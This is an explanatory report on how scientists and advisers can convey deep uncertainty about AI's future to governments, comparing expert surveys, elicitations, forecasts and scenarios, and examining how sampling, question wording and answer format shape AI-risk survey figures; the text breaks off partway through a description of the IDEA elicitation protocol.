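# Reporting deep uncertainty about the future of AI to governments: expert surveys, scenarios and scientific assessments

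## What deep uncertainty about AI is and who has to report it

Governments ask scientists what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do in the coming years because they have to set rules, budgets and training programmes before anyone knows. The scientists disagree widely. In early 2026, the main assessment that governments had commissioned, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gave no single forecast for 2030. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that progress could slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, and that experts had little consensus on which to expect.

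Forecasts of when AI will match people at most work vary even more. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared several in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the US research organisation RAND. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047. Prediction markets, and models that extrapolate from computing power, gave central estimates in the 2030s. Some heads of AI laboratories expected it within one to four years. Part of the gap arises because the survey dates from 2023 and the sources do not all define the target in the same way. But Sarma and colleagues also observed that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

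Somebody has to present that spread to the minister in a form that supports a decision. The right form depends on the kind of uncertainty.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Discussions of deep uncertainty usually start with a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn down, but it knows from records of thousands of similar houses how often fires occur. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can assemble a group of similar cases. The arrival of machines that can do most human work is such a situation.

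Knight's argument still allows people to give odds. He noticed that someone who faces a single case tends to express an opinion as a probability anyway, and then acts on it as on any other probability. He also thought that even these judgements show some regularity when grouped, which is why a forecaster's past record can be worth checking. A report on AI can therefore include a figure such as 20%, as long as readers understand that it expresses a judgement and does not come from a count of past cases.

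Deep uncertainty is a wider idea. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of policy for the distant future, used the term for decisions where analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the models that describe how the main driving forces interact;
- the probabilities to attach to the key variables in those models;
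- how to value the possible outcomes.

Knight's distinction concerns probabilities. Lempert and colleagues added questions about how the world works and what is worth having, and they counted uncertainty as deep when the parties disagree about these things as well as when they don't know them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a current guide to the field, keeps all three parts. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a study for British policymakers, instead defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which outcomes, and even the range of possibilities, are unknown. It adds that more data cannot resolve such uncertainty. That is too strong for AI, because data can resolve some of the disputes.

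The definition affects whether a government should ask for a forecast at all. Lempert and colleagues warned that a policy carefully tuned to one "best guess" may fail when something unexpected happens, and Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, added that predictions offered under these conditions can often undermine trust. Sarma and colleagues are less severe, holding that some inputs do help with prediction, such as trends in computing power, which follow from the economics of hardware. The two positions can be reconciled because a long series of data on computer chips is fairly close to Knight's "risk", while a claim about what a whole society will do with the chips is far from it.

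### What experts disagree about

The phrase "experts disagree about AI" covers at least four disputes, and the same person can be optimistic in one and pessimistic in another.

The most visible disagreement is about how fast AI capabilities will grow. Some experts expect shortages of data and energy, and diminishing returns on ever larger investments, to slow progress. Others expect progress to accelerate as AI systems help with AI research, so that each advance speeds up the next. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in May 2024, already recorded that different experts thought slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress possible.

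Two experts who agreed on all of that could still disagree about whether the systems will do as people intend and whether people can keep control of them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares the arguments of two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are manageable, because he expects development to be gradual and because countermeasures have followed every earlier technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superhuman system, because that would require very complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on what present systems can do. They disagree about how soon more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

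How society will respond to AI is a separate uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues reported that some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages significantly. Experts disagree just as much about how quickly AI will be adopted. Coding assistants became common among software developers within one to four years of release, but medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and staff training. An expert thinking of coding assistants will give a minister a different adoption date from one thinking of medical systems.

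Finally, people disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Koçak and colleagues give the example of AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded one such service, cites measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute the measurements, but he doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is the benefit people meant to measure.

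The same study gives a rough estimate of how often optimists and pessimists about AI really disagree. Koçak and colleagues used a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. On extinction, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, meaning that one person could not hold both views. The share was 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. In most of the pairs on jobs, the optimist and the pessimist could therefore both have been right. The guests of one podcast don't represent the profession, and human coders checked the models' work for only thirty speakers, so the percentages are indicative at best.

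Whoever writes the assessment can use this distinction. New measurements can narrow a dispute about capabilities, and experiments may narrow one about control, but no measurement will settle whether an artificial companion is a friend. Koçak and colleagues expect negotiation to help more than evidence where people's values differ. In a report to government, that means setting out the choice and leaving it to politicians.

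### The evidence dilemma

Even where evidence could settle a question, it may come late. Governments then face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage.

The United Nations (UN) *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses the same term but stresses that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to decide. Its statement of the dilemma leaves out the drawbacks of acting too soon, so a reader who sees only this version could take it as an argument for haste.

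Evidence about AI goes out of date quickly, as one much-quoted measurement shows. The research organisation METR estimates the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the best AI systems can complete half the time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave 2.5 hours as the figure for 2025. In April, Sarma and colleagues cited nearly five hours for a model that METR had tested in December. By June, the Government Office for Science was quoting 12 hours, as of February, which is about five times the figure in the February report. The Government Office for Science also cautions that the measure covers one type of task at partial reliability, so a fivefold rise in it does not mean a fivefold rise in usefulness or danger.

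As a partial solution, Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what evidence would force a rethink. Their examples include AI systems that complete several-week software projects unaided, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. This shortens the delay between evidence and action, but it doesn't help with harms that give no warning.

### Survey, elicitation, forecast and scenario

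Ministers receive several kinds of document about the future of AI, and readers often take one kind for another.

| Product | Question it answers | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | What do people in this field think at present? | The spread of views among those who replied |
| Expert elicitation | What do chosen experts judge, after a structured procedure has drawn out their estimates? | Probabilities or estimates, often with reasons |
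| Forecast | How probable is a stated event by a stated date? | A number that one can later check against events |
| Scenario | If the world went this way, would our plan still work? | A coherent description, with no claim that it will come true |

The categories overlap, since an elicitation can produce forecasts and a survey can ask for them, but it matters which question the reader thinks has been answered. In the survey that gave 2047 as the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task, the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The second question covers economic deployment as well as capability, but that difference alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a 69-year gap. Both numbers are sound as records of what researchers said, but anyone who wants a forecast has to decide which to believe.

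A signed statement is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the signatories agree with one another. In 2023 many prominent researchers signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed initiatives on global governance. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of technological prediction, criticises his response for treating the statement as if experts all agreed with it, when they were deeply divided.

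Elicitation can separate what people want from what they expect, which a simple poll can conflate. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed policymakers, researchers and campaigning organisations about European AI governance using a two-round Delphi, a procedure in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. It asked both what was desirable and what was probable. Participants thought greater citizen participation desirable but less likely to happen.

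Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that collected forecasts in the strict sense. Forecasters were asked whether AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusual accuracy, gave 8%. The outcome will make one group look better calibrated, but a single event cannot prove that it is.

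Nobody can score a scenario in that way. The Government Office for Science describes five futures for 2030, from a slowdown with little disruption to a take-off with severe risks, and explicitly leaves out how likely each one is. Giving each a one-in-five chance would add a forecast that the office did not make.

### Why an average can mislead

A small calculation shows what a minister loses when an adviser boils the range down to one number. Suppose that AI has a 50% chance of making a country better off by 100 units and a 50% chance of making it worse off by 100. The average is

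0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0.

A briefing that gave only the average would lead the minister to expect no change, even though some change is certain here.

A safeguard that halves the loss but takes 4 units off both outcomes would change them to 96 and −54. Their average is 21, so the safeguard is well worth adopting. In a country where AI really would change nothing, the average without the safeguard is also zero, but adding it would only lose 4 units, so the same average is compatible with opposite advice.

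A single average is even less informative when experts disagree. Suppose half the experts put the chance of the loss at 10% and the other half at 90%. The first group expects an average of +80 and the second −80. The pooled average is again zero, a view that none of them holds. Yet the safeguard is worthwhile, on average, whenever the chance of loss is above 8% (4 divided by the 50 units it would save), and both groups put the chance higher than that. A minister who sees the two positions can see that they support the same measure, which the pooled figure conceals.

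The example simplifies the problem by assuming that everyone measures gains and losses on the same scale, but judging by the argument over AI companions, they may not.

### The bodies that report to governments

Five bodies come up repeatedly in this field.

- The International AI Safety Report goes back to the summit on AI safety that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, with advisers whom more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate, and its writers make no specific policy recommendations.
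- The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and its 40 members began three-year terms in February 2026, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July and expects the first comprehensive one in 2027.
- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries that analyses economic and social policy. It has developed four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030.
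- The UK Government Office for Science supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and runs foresight studies for other departments. It built its first AI scenarios in 2023 and published an updated set in June 2026.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, assesses climate research for governments and developed much of the method that the newer bodies borrow. The UN panel's mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" repeats a formula that the IPCC has long used of itself.

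The four that deal with AI are less independent of one another than they may seem. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other members of the panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Report. Bengio and colleagues reproduce the OECD's scenarios, and the Government Office for Science cites Bengio and colleagues. A judgement that appears in all four may therefore have come from only one of them.

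The public does not always get the full wording. The Australian Government's web page about the 2026 report repeats that AI could slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically, but leaves out the lack of expert consensus on which is most likely. It then goes straight on to a need for better risk management.

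## Choosing the experts and wording the questions

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. Its best-known question is how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer, 10% in the newest round, is one of the most quoted numbers about the dangers of AI.

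It is compatible with two other surveys that seem to contradict it, because different people were answering different questions. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future) put a similar question to leading figures in AI safety, and the median answer was 25%. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey that asked thousands of AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk.

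### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts ran the newest round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, 2,052 people replied, about 10%. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the mean estimate was 18.3% and the median 10%. Across all three wordings of that question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

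AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the earlier rounds, which used almost the same questions. The last column of the table gives the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey year | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or similar | High-level machine intelligence (50% chance) |
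|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% (for "extremely bad" outcomes) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The median estimate of the chance of disaster doubled between the last two rounds, but this probably exaggerates the change in opinion, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to be 5% or 10%, and a small shift among respondents can move it from one to the other. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, had already answered 10% or more. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so a somewhat different group may have answered.

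*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which many documents still quote. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors in October 2023 and asked about the worst outcomes in two ways.

Nearly all respondents received a question about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity (the forecasting site Mantic (2024) reproduces the wording). They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the median answers in 2016 were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. (Each respondent's figures had to add up to 100%, but the medians do not.) The median for "extremely bad" was again 5% in 2023. That year 68% of participants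 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, according to AI Impacts' own summary.

Nearly everyone also received a question that mentioned extinction or disempowerment directly, in one of three wordings that AI Impacts assigned at random. About half (1,321 people) estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause such an outcome, and their median was 5%. About a quarter saw a version that added "within the next 100 years". Their median was also 5%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, cites a mean of 14.4% for this version. The rest estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%.

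That last result is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Each respondent saw only one wording, so no individual was inconsistent. But the groups were random samples of the same population, and the group asked the narrower question gave the higher median. Perhaps a named cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. The habit of answering in round numbers may also exaggerate the gap, but the gap is still a reason not to treat either figure as precise.

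### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts counts anyone who has recently published in one of its chosen venues as an expert. This rule prevents AI Impacts from hand-picking experts, but the sample probably contains too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced systems, because they publish less and less in those venues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

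O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a wider group, drawing authors from an online repository of research papers. These included scientists in other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. Of those who answered, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The survey was available only in English, and 8% of those who gave a country worked in China.

The summit survey had a much narrower population. The organisers invited people they regarded as leaders in reducing existential risk, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. Most people who choose that career already think the danger is considerable, and the organisers cautioned that the sample probably leans towards concern. A government may well want to hear from this community, but its median answer is not an estimate of what AI researchers in general believe.

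A public audience can be even more pessimistic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers attendees gave before an event on the subject at Harvard University.

| Who answered | Median | Mean | Difference in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | None (the general AI Impacts wording) |
| Authors at six AI venues, 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | None |
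| Leading figures in AI safety, 2026 | 25% | 34% | Added "before 2100" and omitted "severe" |
| Audience at a Harvard event | In the 40–60% band | 50.5% | Added the word "unimpeded" and offered bands to choose from |

Selection very likely explains much of the gap between 5% and 50%, but not all of it, because the wording varied a little and the surveys took place at different times. The Harvard study lists the self-selected audience among the likely reasons for its high figures.

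Lists of well-known names are less reliable than any of these. *The AI Risk Spectrum* collects published estimates from eleven people, ranging from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). The median is 20%, using the midpoint where someone gave a range. But the median depends on who is included, and replacing a few of the eleven could have moved it to 10% or 50%. Interviews with insiders have the same weakness. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree.

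Asking AI systems instead of surveying experts may not give governments independent estimates, because the models' training data probably include the published expert surveys. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the human answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' narrower range is not evidence of better knowledge, since their output may largely repeat the survey results that governments want to check.

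### Who replies

A well-chosen population does not help much if the people who answer don't represent it. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) stated the usual objection to the AI Impacts surveys, that researchers who see little danger may never have opened the questionnaire. Sarma and colleagues mention another possible bias, towards researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

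AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 2023 round against critics of the method. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts offered payment, generally $50, and sent many reminders. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in annoyance when extinction came up. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as respondents overall.

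AI Impacts compared respondents with non-respondents on some characteristics. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so their low response rate may have made the results slightly too extreme. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, but those who did gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment, so their low response rate may have made the results too reassuring.

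These checks make it hard to believe that a few alarmed enthusiasts produced the 5% median. They are weaker evidence about the 85% who never replied, because someone who completes the survey despite having hardly thought about the subject may still differ from someone who deletes the email. Mitchell, for example, doesn't respond to strangers who ask her for more work, and she suspects that such surveys attract junior people with less email.

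A rough calculation shows how much depends on those who stay silent. In 2024 about 10% of those invited replied, and 51% of the respondents put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Suppose that only one in five of the others would have done so. The share among all the researchers would then be

0.10 × 51% + 0.90 × 20% = 23%.

The median would drop below 10%, but almost a quarter of the field would still put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. An adviser can therefore say fairly safely that a substantial minority of researchers take the danger seriously, though the median is less robust.

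Response rates are difficult to compare. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% for their UCL survey, which counts the 7,595 people who started it out of 99,516 invited. They analysed 4,260 responses from people who finished it and gave consent, or 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts uses this lower figure when it criticises the survey. Calculated the same way, the rate for AI Impacts' own 2024 round is 8%, but the rate among eligible researchers would be higher because some invitations went to people who should not have received one.

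None of these rates is unusual. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis that found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect only about 10%. Surveys with fewer and more personal invitations may get higher rates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 20% of the 826 experts invited directly completed the survey. A low rate is a reason to ask what the organisers did to detect bias, but it does not show that bias exists.

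### Open and closed questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe AI is an existential threat. Some also instructed respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

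The point about assumptions applies to the question with five outcomes, where respondents must assume that such machines already exist, but not to the general question on extinction, where a researcher who thinks the machines impossible can answer 0%. The median answer to each question was 5% in 2023, so the assumption does not seem to have caused the result.

Dietterich's wider complaint is harder to dismiss. He objects that a question that names extinction and asks for a number puts the idea in front of people who might never have raised it, and doesn't require them to justify the number. He doubts that most of them think carefully before they answer. Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether researchers regard the risk as real, since people had often assumed that nobody in the field was worried. AI Impacts concedes that the answers are rough estimates and sensibly recommends more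 thorough study over acting on the exact figures, but headline writers rarely show the same caution.

Critics have also pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funding comes from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that gives great weight to existential risks. Grace answers that she has written at length on the arguments against expecting AI to destroy humanity. Readers can inspect the questions regardless of the funding, and a survey that doesn't mention extinction is a better test of Dietterich's complaint.

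The UCL survey contains such a question. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank space. They received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%), while existential risk came to 3.4%.

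Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that hand sorting involves judgement, and adds that a larger group worried about whether people could control advanced AI. The results table lists alignment and control (4.0%), the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk these come to 10.4% at most, since one answer could count in several categories. A fair comparison would combine the other categories in the same way, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned some kind of bad or careless use. The ranking does not change, but the 3% figure for existential risk depends on how finely the coders divided the subject.

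The same survey shows that offering a list of options changes the answers. When O'Donovan and colleagues gave the researchers a list of harms, the researchers most often selected disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In the open question, privacy reached only 4.0%, security 1.2% and fraud 0.9%. People will agree that a listed harm is serious even if they would not have thought of it first. The researchers could also select more than one harm from the list, which made high percentages easier to reach.

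The AI Impacts surveys also include a list of this kind, and here the two projects' results are more alike. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. In both surveys, more researchers worried about misinformation than about AI escaping control.

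A single researcher could have given the typical answer to both surveys. She might think that AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and still worry most about fake videos because she already sees them and considers them almost certain to get worse. She would be counted among the 97% in London who named something other than existential risk, and among the half of AI Impacts' respondents who gave 10% or more. The 3% who named existential risk is a share of people, while the 10% is a probability, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

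O'Donovan and colleagues go further, objecting that surveys like AI Impacts' hide the diversity of opinion by treating researchers as forecasters. They also urge policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Their criticism is fair when applied to a headline median, but less so for the full results, which range from 0% to 100%. The survey isn't enough to support their advice to policymakers, because how much a government should spend on preventing a danger depends on how bad it would be and what prevention costs, as well as how often people name it.

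The AI Impacts results also leave policy questions unresolved. In 2024, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, but they split almost evenly on the best pace for AI development over the next five years: 34% favoured a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

### The outcome and the date

Headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, but the survey question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of that probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. Some written comments suggest that many respondents had other disasters in mind.

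Even specialists interpret the phrase differently, so two people who expect the same future could give different numbers. One participant in the summit survey put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought need not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. A survey meant to inform decisions about extinction should have one question about extinction alone and a separate one about loss of control.

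Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it, partly because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. More detail would make the answers easier to interpret, but it could also change them, as the higher median for the question about loss of control suggests. AI Impacts was therefore right to ask the general question as well.

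"Catastrophic" is no clearer unless the survey gives a threshold. The Delphi study set one at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable harm, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). That threshold is far short of the end of humanity, so the study's percentages do not belong in the same table as those above.

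Definitions affect forecasts of dates as well as dangers. In the 2023 round, the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour were 69 years apart. By 2024 the gap had narrowed to 56 years (2042 against 2098), but AI Impacts still cannot fully explain it. The summit survey used a less demanding definition, the ability to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and its median date was 2033. Some participants said they would have given earlier dates if the question had covered only work on a computer.

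A time limit may have little effect on the answers, though it should matter just as much. The general extinction question in 2023 had no deadline, and another version limited the period to 100 years. The medians were the same and the means differed by less than two percentage points. Respondents may think the danger will come within 100 years or not at all, or they may have given the deadline little thought. Each person saw only one version, so the survey cannot distinguish these explanations.

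A government that needs a risk estimate for the next parliamentary term has to ask experts for one, because it can't be worked out from an estimate for 2100. If the summit's median of 25% by 2100 were spread evenly over the remaining years, it would amount to about 0.4% a year, or 2% over five years. But the respondents did not have an even spread in mind, since they also expected highly capable AI by about 2033, and the risk presumably rises after it arrives.

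### Percentages, odds and words

The form of the answer can change a result more than anything discussed so far. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, published an experiment that asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. One example was being killed by lightning, which the institute put at 1 in 300,000.

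*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, by a critic of the institute, describes this as a 750,000-fold difference. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of 15 million is 750,000. The interpretation is less certain because the second version both asked for odds, which make very small numbers easy to write, and gave people examples of very small numbers. The lightning example may have corrected a vague sense that 5% means "unlikely", or it may have pulled answers down towards its own probability. An experiment that changed the format and the examples separately could show which had the greater effect.

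An author of the institute's later panel report replied that the critic was confusing ordinary wording effects with a special difficulty in measuring low probabilities. AI Impacts gave its own reasons for doubting that the experiment undermines its surveys. It argued that a researcher who meant one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many respondents also gave figures much higher than 5%, and those who had thought a good deal about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. AI Impacts knew of no other study that had found such a large effect.

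These are good arguments against the idea that the researchers' 5% was a clumsy way of writing "almost zero". They don't show that researchers would give the same answer in both formats. But the experiment surveyed the public about extinction in general, so it would be wrong to divide the AI Impacts median by 750,000. Future surveys should put each form of the question to a randomly chosen half of the sample and publish both results, even if they disagree.

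Smaller choices of format also matter. At the Harvard event, people picked a percentage range, so answers of 41% and 59% counted as the same. For questions about dates, AI Impacts gives some respondents a list of years and asks for probabilities, and gives others probabilities and asks for years. It assigns the format at random and keeps both because such details affected the answers in earlier rounds.

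### A checklist for judging a survey figure

Ministers see most survey figures as a single line in a news report. In October 2026 the online publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The table applies the questions an adviser should ask about any such figure.

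| What to find out | The Cybernews figure |
|---|---|
| Whom did the organisers count as experts? | People who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. This is a looser test than AI Impacts uses. |
| How many answered, out of how many invited? | 103 answered. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. |
| Did respondents raise the danger themselves? | No. They judged one that the question described. |
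| What exactly is the outcome? | A "major risk" to humanity, which people could take to mean serious harm or extinction. |
| Does the question assume anything? | It concerns a system that can improve itself. Only 26.2% thought that AI already had this ability. |
| By when? | Within five years, so the figure is not comparable with one for 2100. |
| In what form did people answer? | In words such as "very plausible", which may mean 30% to one person and 80% to another. |
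| Is the percentage a share of people or a probability? | A share of people. It does not mean that researchers see a 30% chance of disaster. |
| Do other questions in the survey point the same way? | Only partly. 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-run effect on humanity, and 9.7% an extremely negative one. |
| How old are the answers? | They date from 1 to 9 October 2026, nearly two years after the latest AI Impacts survey. |

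## Asking about harms and benefits under stated conditions

Dietterich objected to survey questions that build in an assumption, but an assumption can make a question more useful to a government if respondents can see it and also answer for the alternatives. One such question is "How likely is a catastrophe if AI progress is rapid?" The answer is a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an outcome if a stated scenario comes true. Climate scientists already report this way, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites the IPCC's predictions of global temperature under various scenarios of air pollution.

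### What the condition adds

An unconditional estimate mixes two judgements: how likely each scenario is, and how likely harm would be in it. With only two scenarios,

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow).

Suppose that two advisers both put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5%, and that neither sees any danger if progress is slow. One thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and would bring a 10% risk of catastrophe. The other thinks rapid progress has only a 10% chance but would bring a 50% risk. A government that asked only for their overall estimates would think they agreed. It would have no warning that, if progress turned out to be rapid, the first adviser's estimate would rise to 10% and the second's to 50%.

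An actual survey of economic forecasts shows the same problem. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports what economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public predicted for the American economy when surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s was 2.5%, close to the recent rate. Under rapid AI progress, their median forecast was 3.5%, and they expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They gave the rapid scenario an average probability of only 14%, so it had little influence on their overall forecast. A finance ministry that saw only the overall forecast would have little reason to prepare for such a fall.

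Karger and colleagues also found from the conditional answers that the experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Research on how firms and workers respond to AI systems would therefore settle more of the argument than better tests of those systems.

Conditions also help when a forecast may change events. If scientists predict a disaster and the government prevents it, the prediction turns out wrong even though it was worth making. A forecast that begins "if governments add no new safeguards" doesn't have this problem, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* recommends conditional forecasts for such cases. However, people can check a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, so if progress up to 2030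 is rapid, nobody will learn how good the forecasts for slow progress were.

### The IDEA protocol, step by step

Few experts have a considered answer to a conditional question ready, so the procedure for eliciting one matters. One well-documented procedure is the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Its developers have used it in conservation, intelligence analysis and biosecurity, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*. Experts make a first estimate before they discuss anything, although the name puts discussion before estimation.

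1. **Investigate.** The organisers explain the questions and give the experts time to look at the evidence. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, a study of African wildlife, this began with a one-hour online meeting at which experts could correct the draft categories. Each expert then sends in a private estimate with reasons, and may skip questions outside their knowledge.
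2. **Discuss.** The organisers show everyone the estimates without names, and the experts discuss why they differ. Some differences disappear here because two people had understood a term differently.
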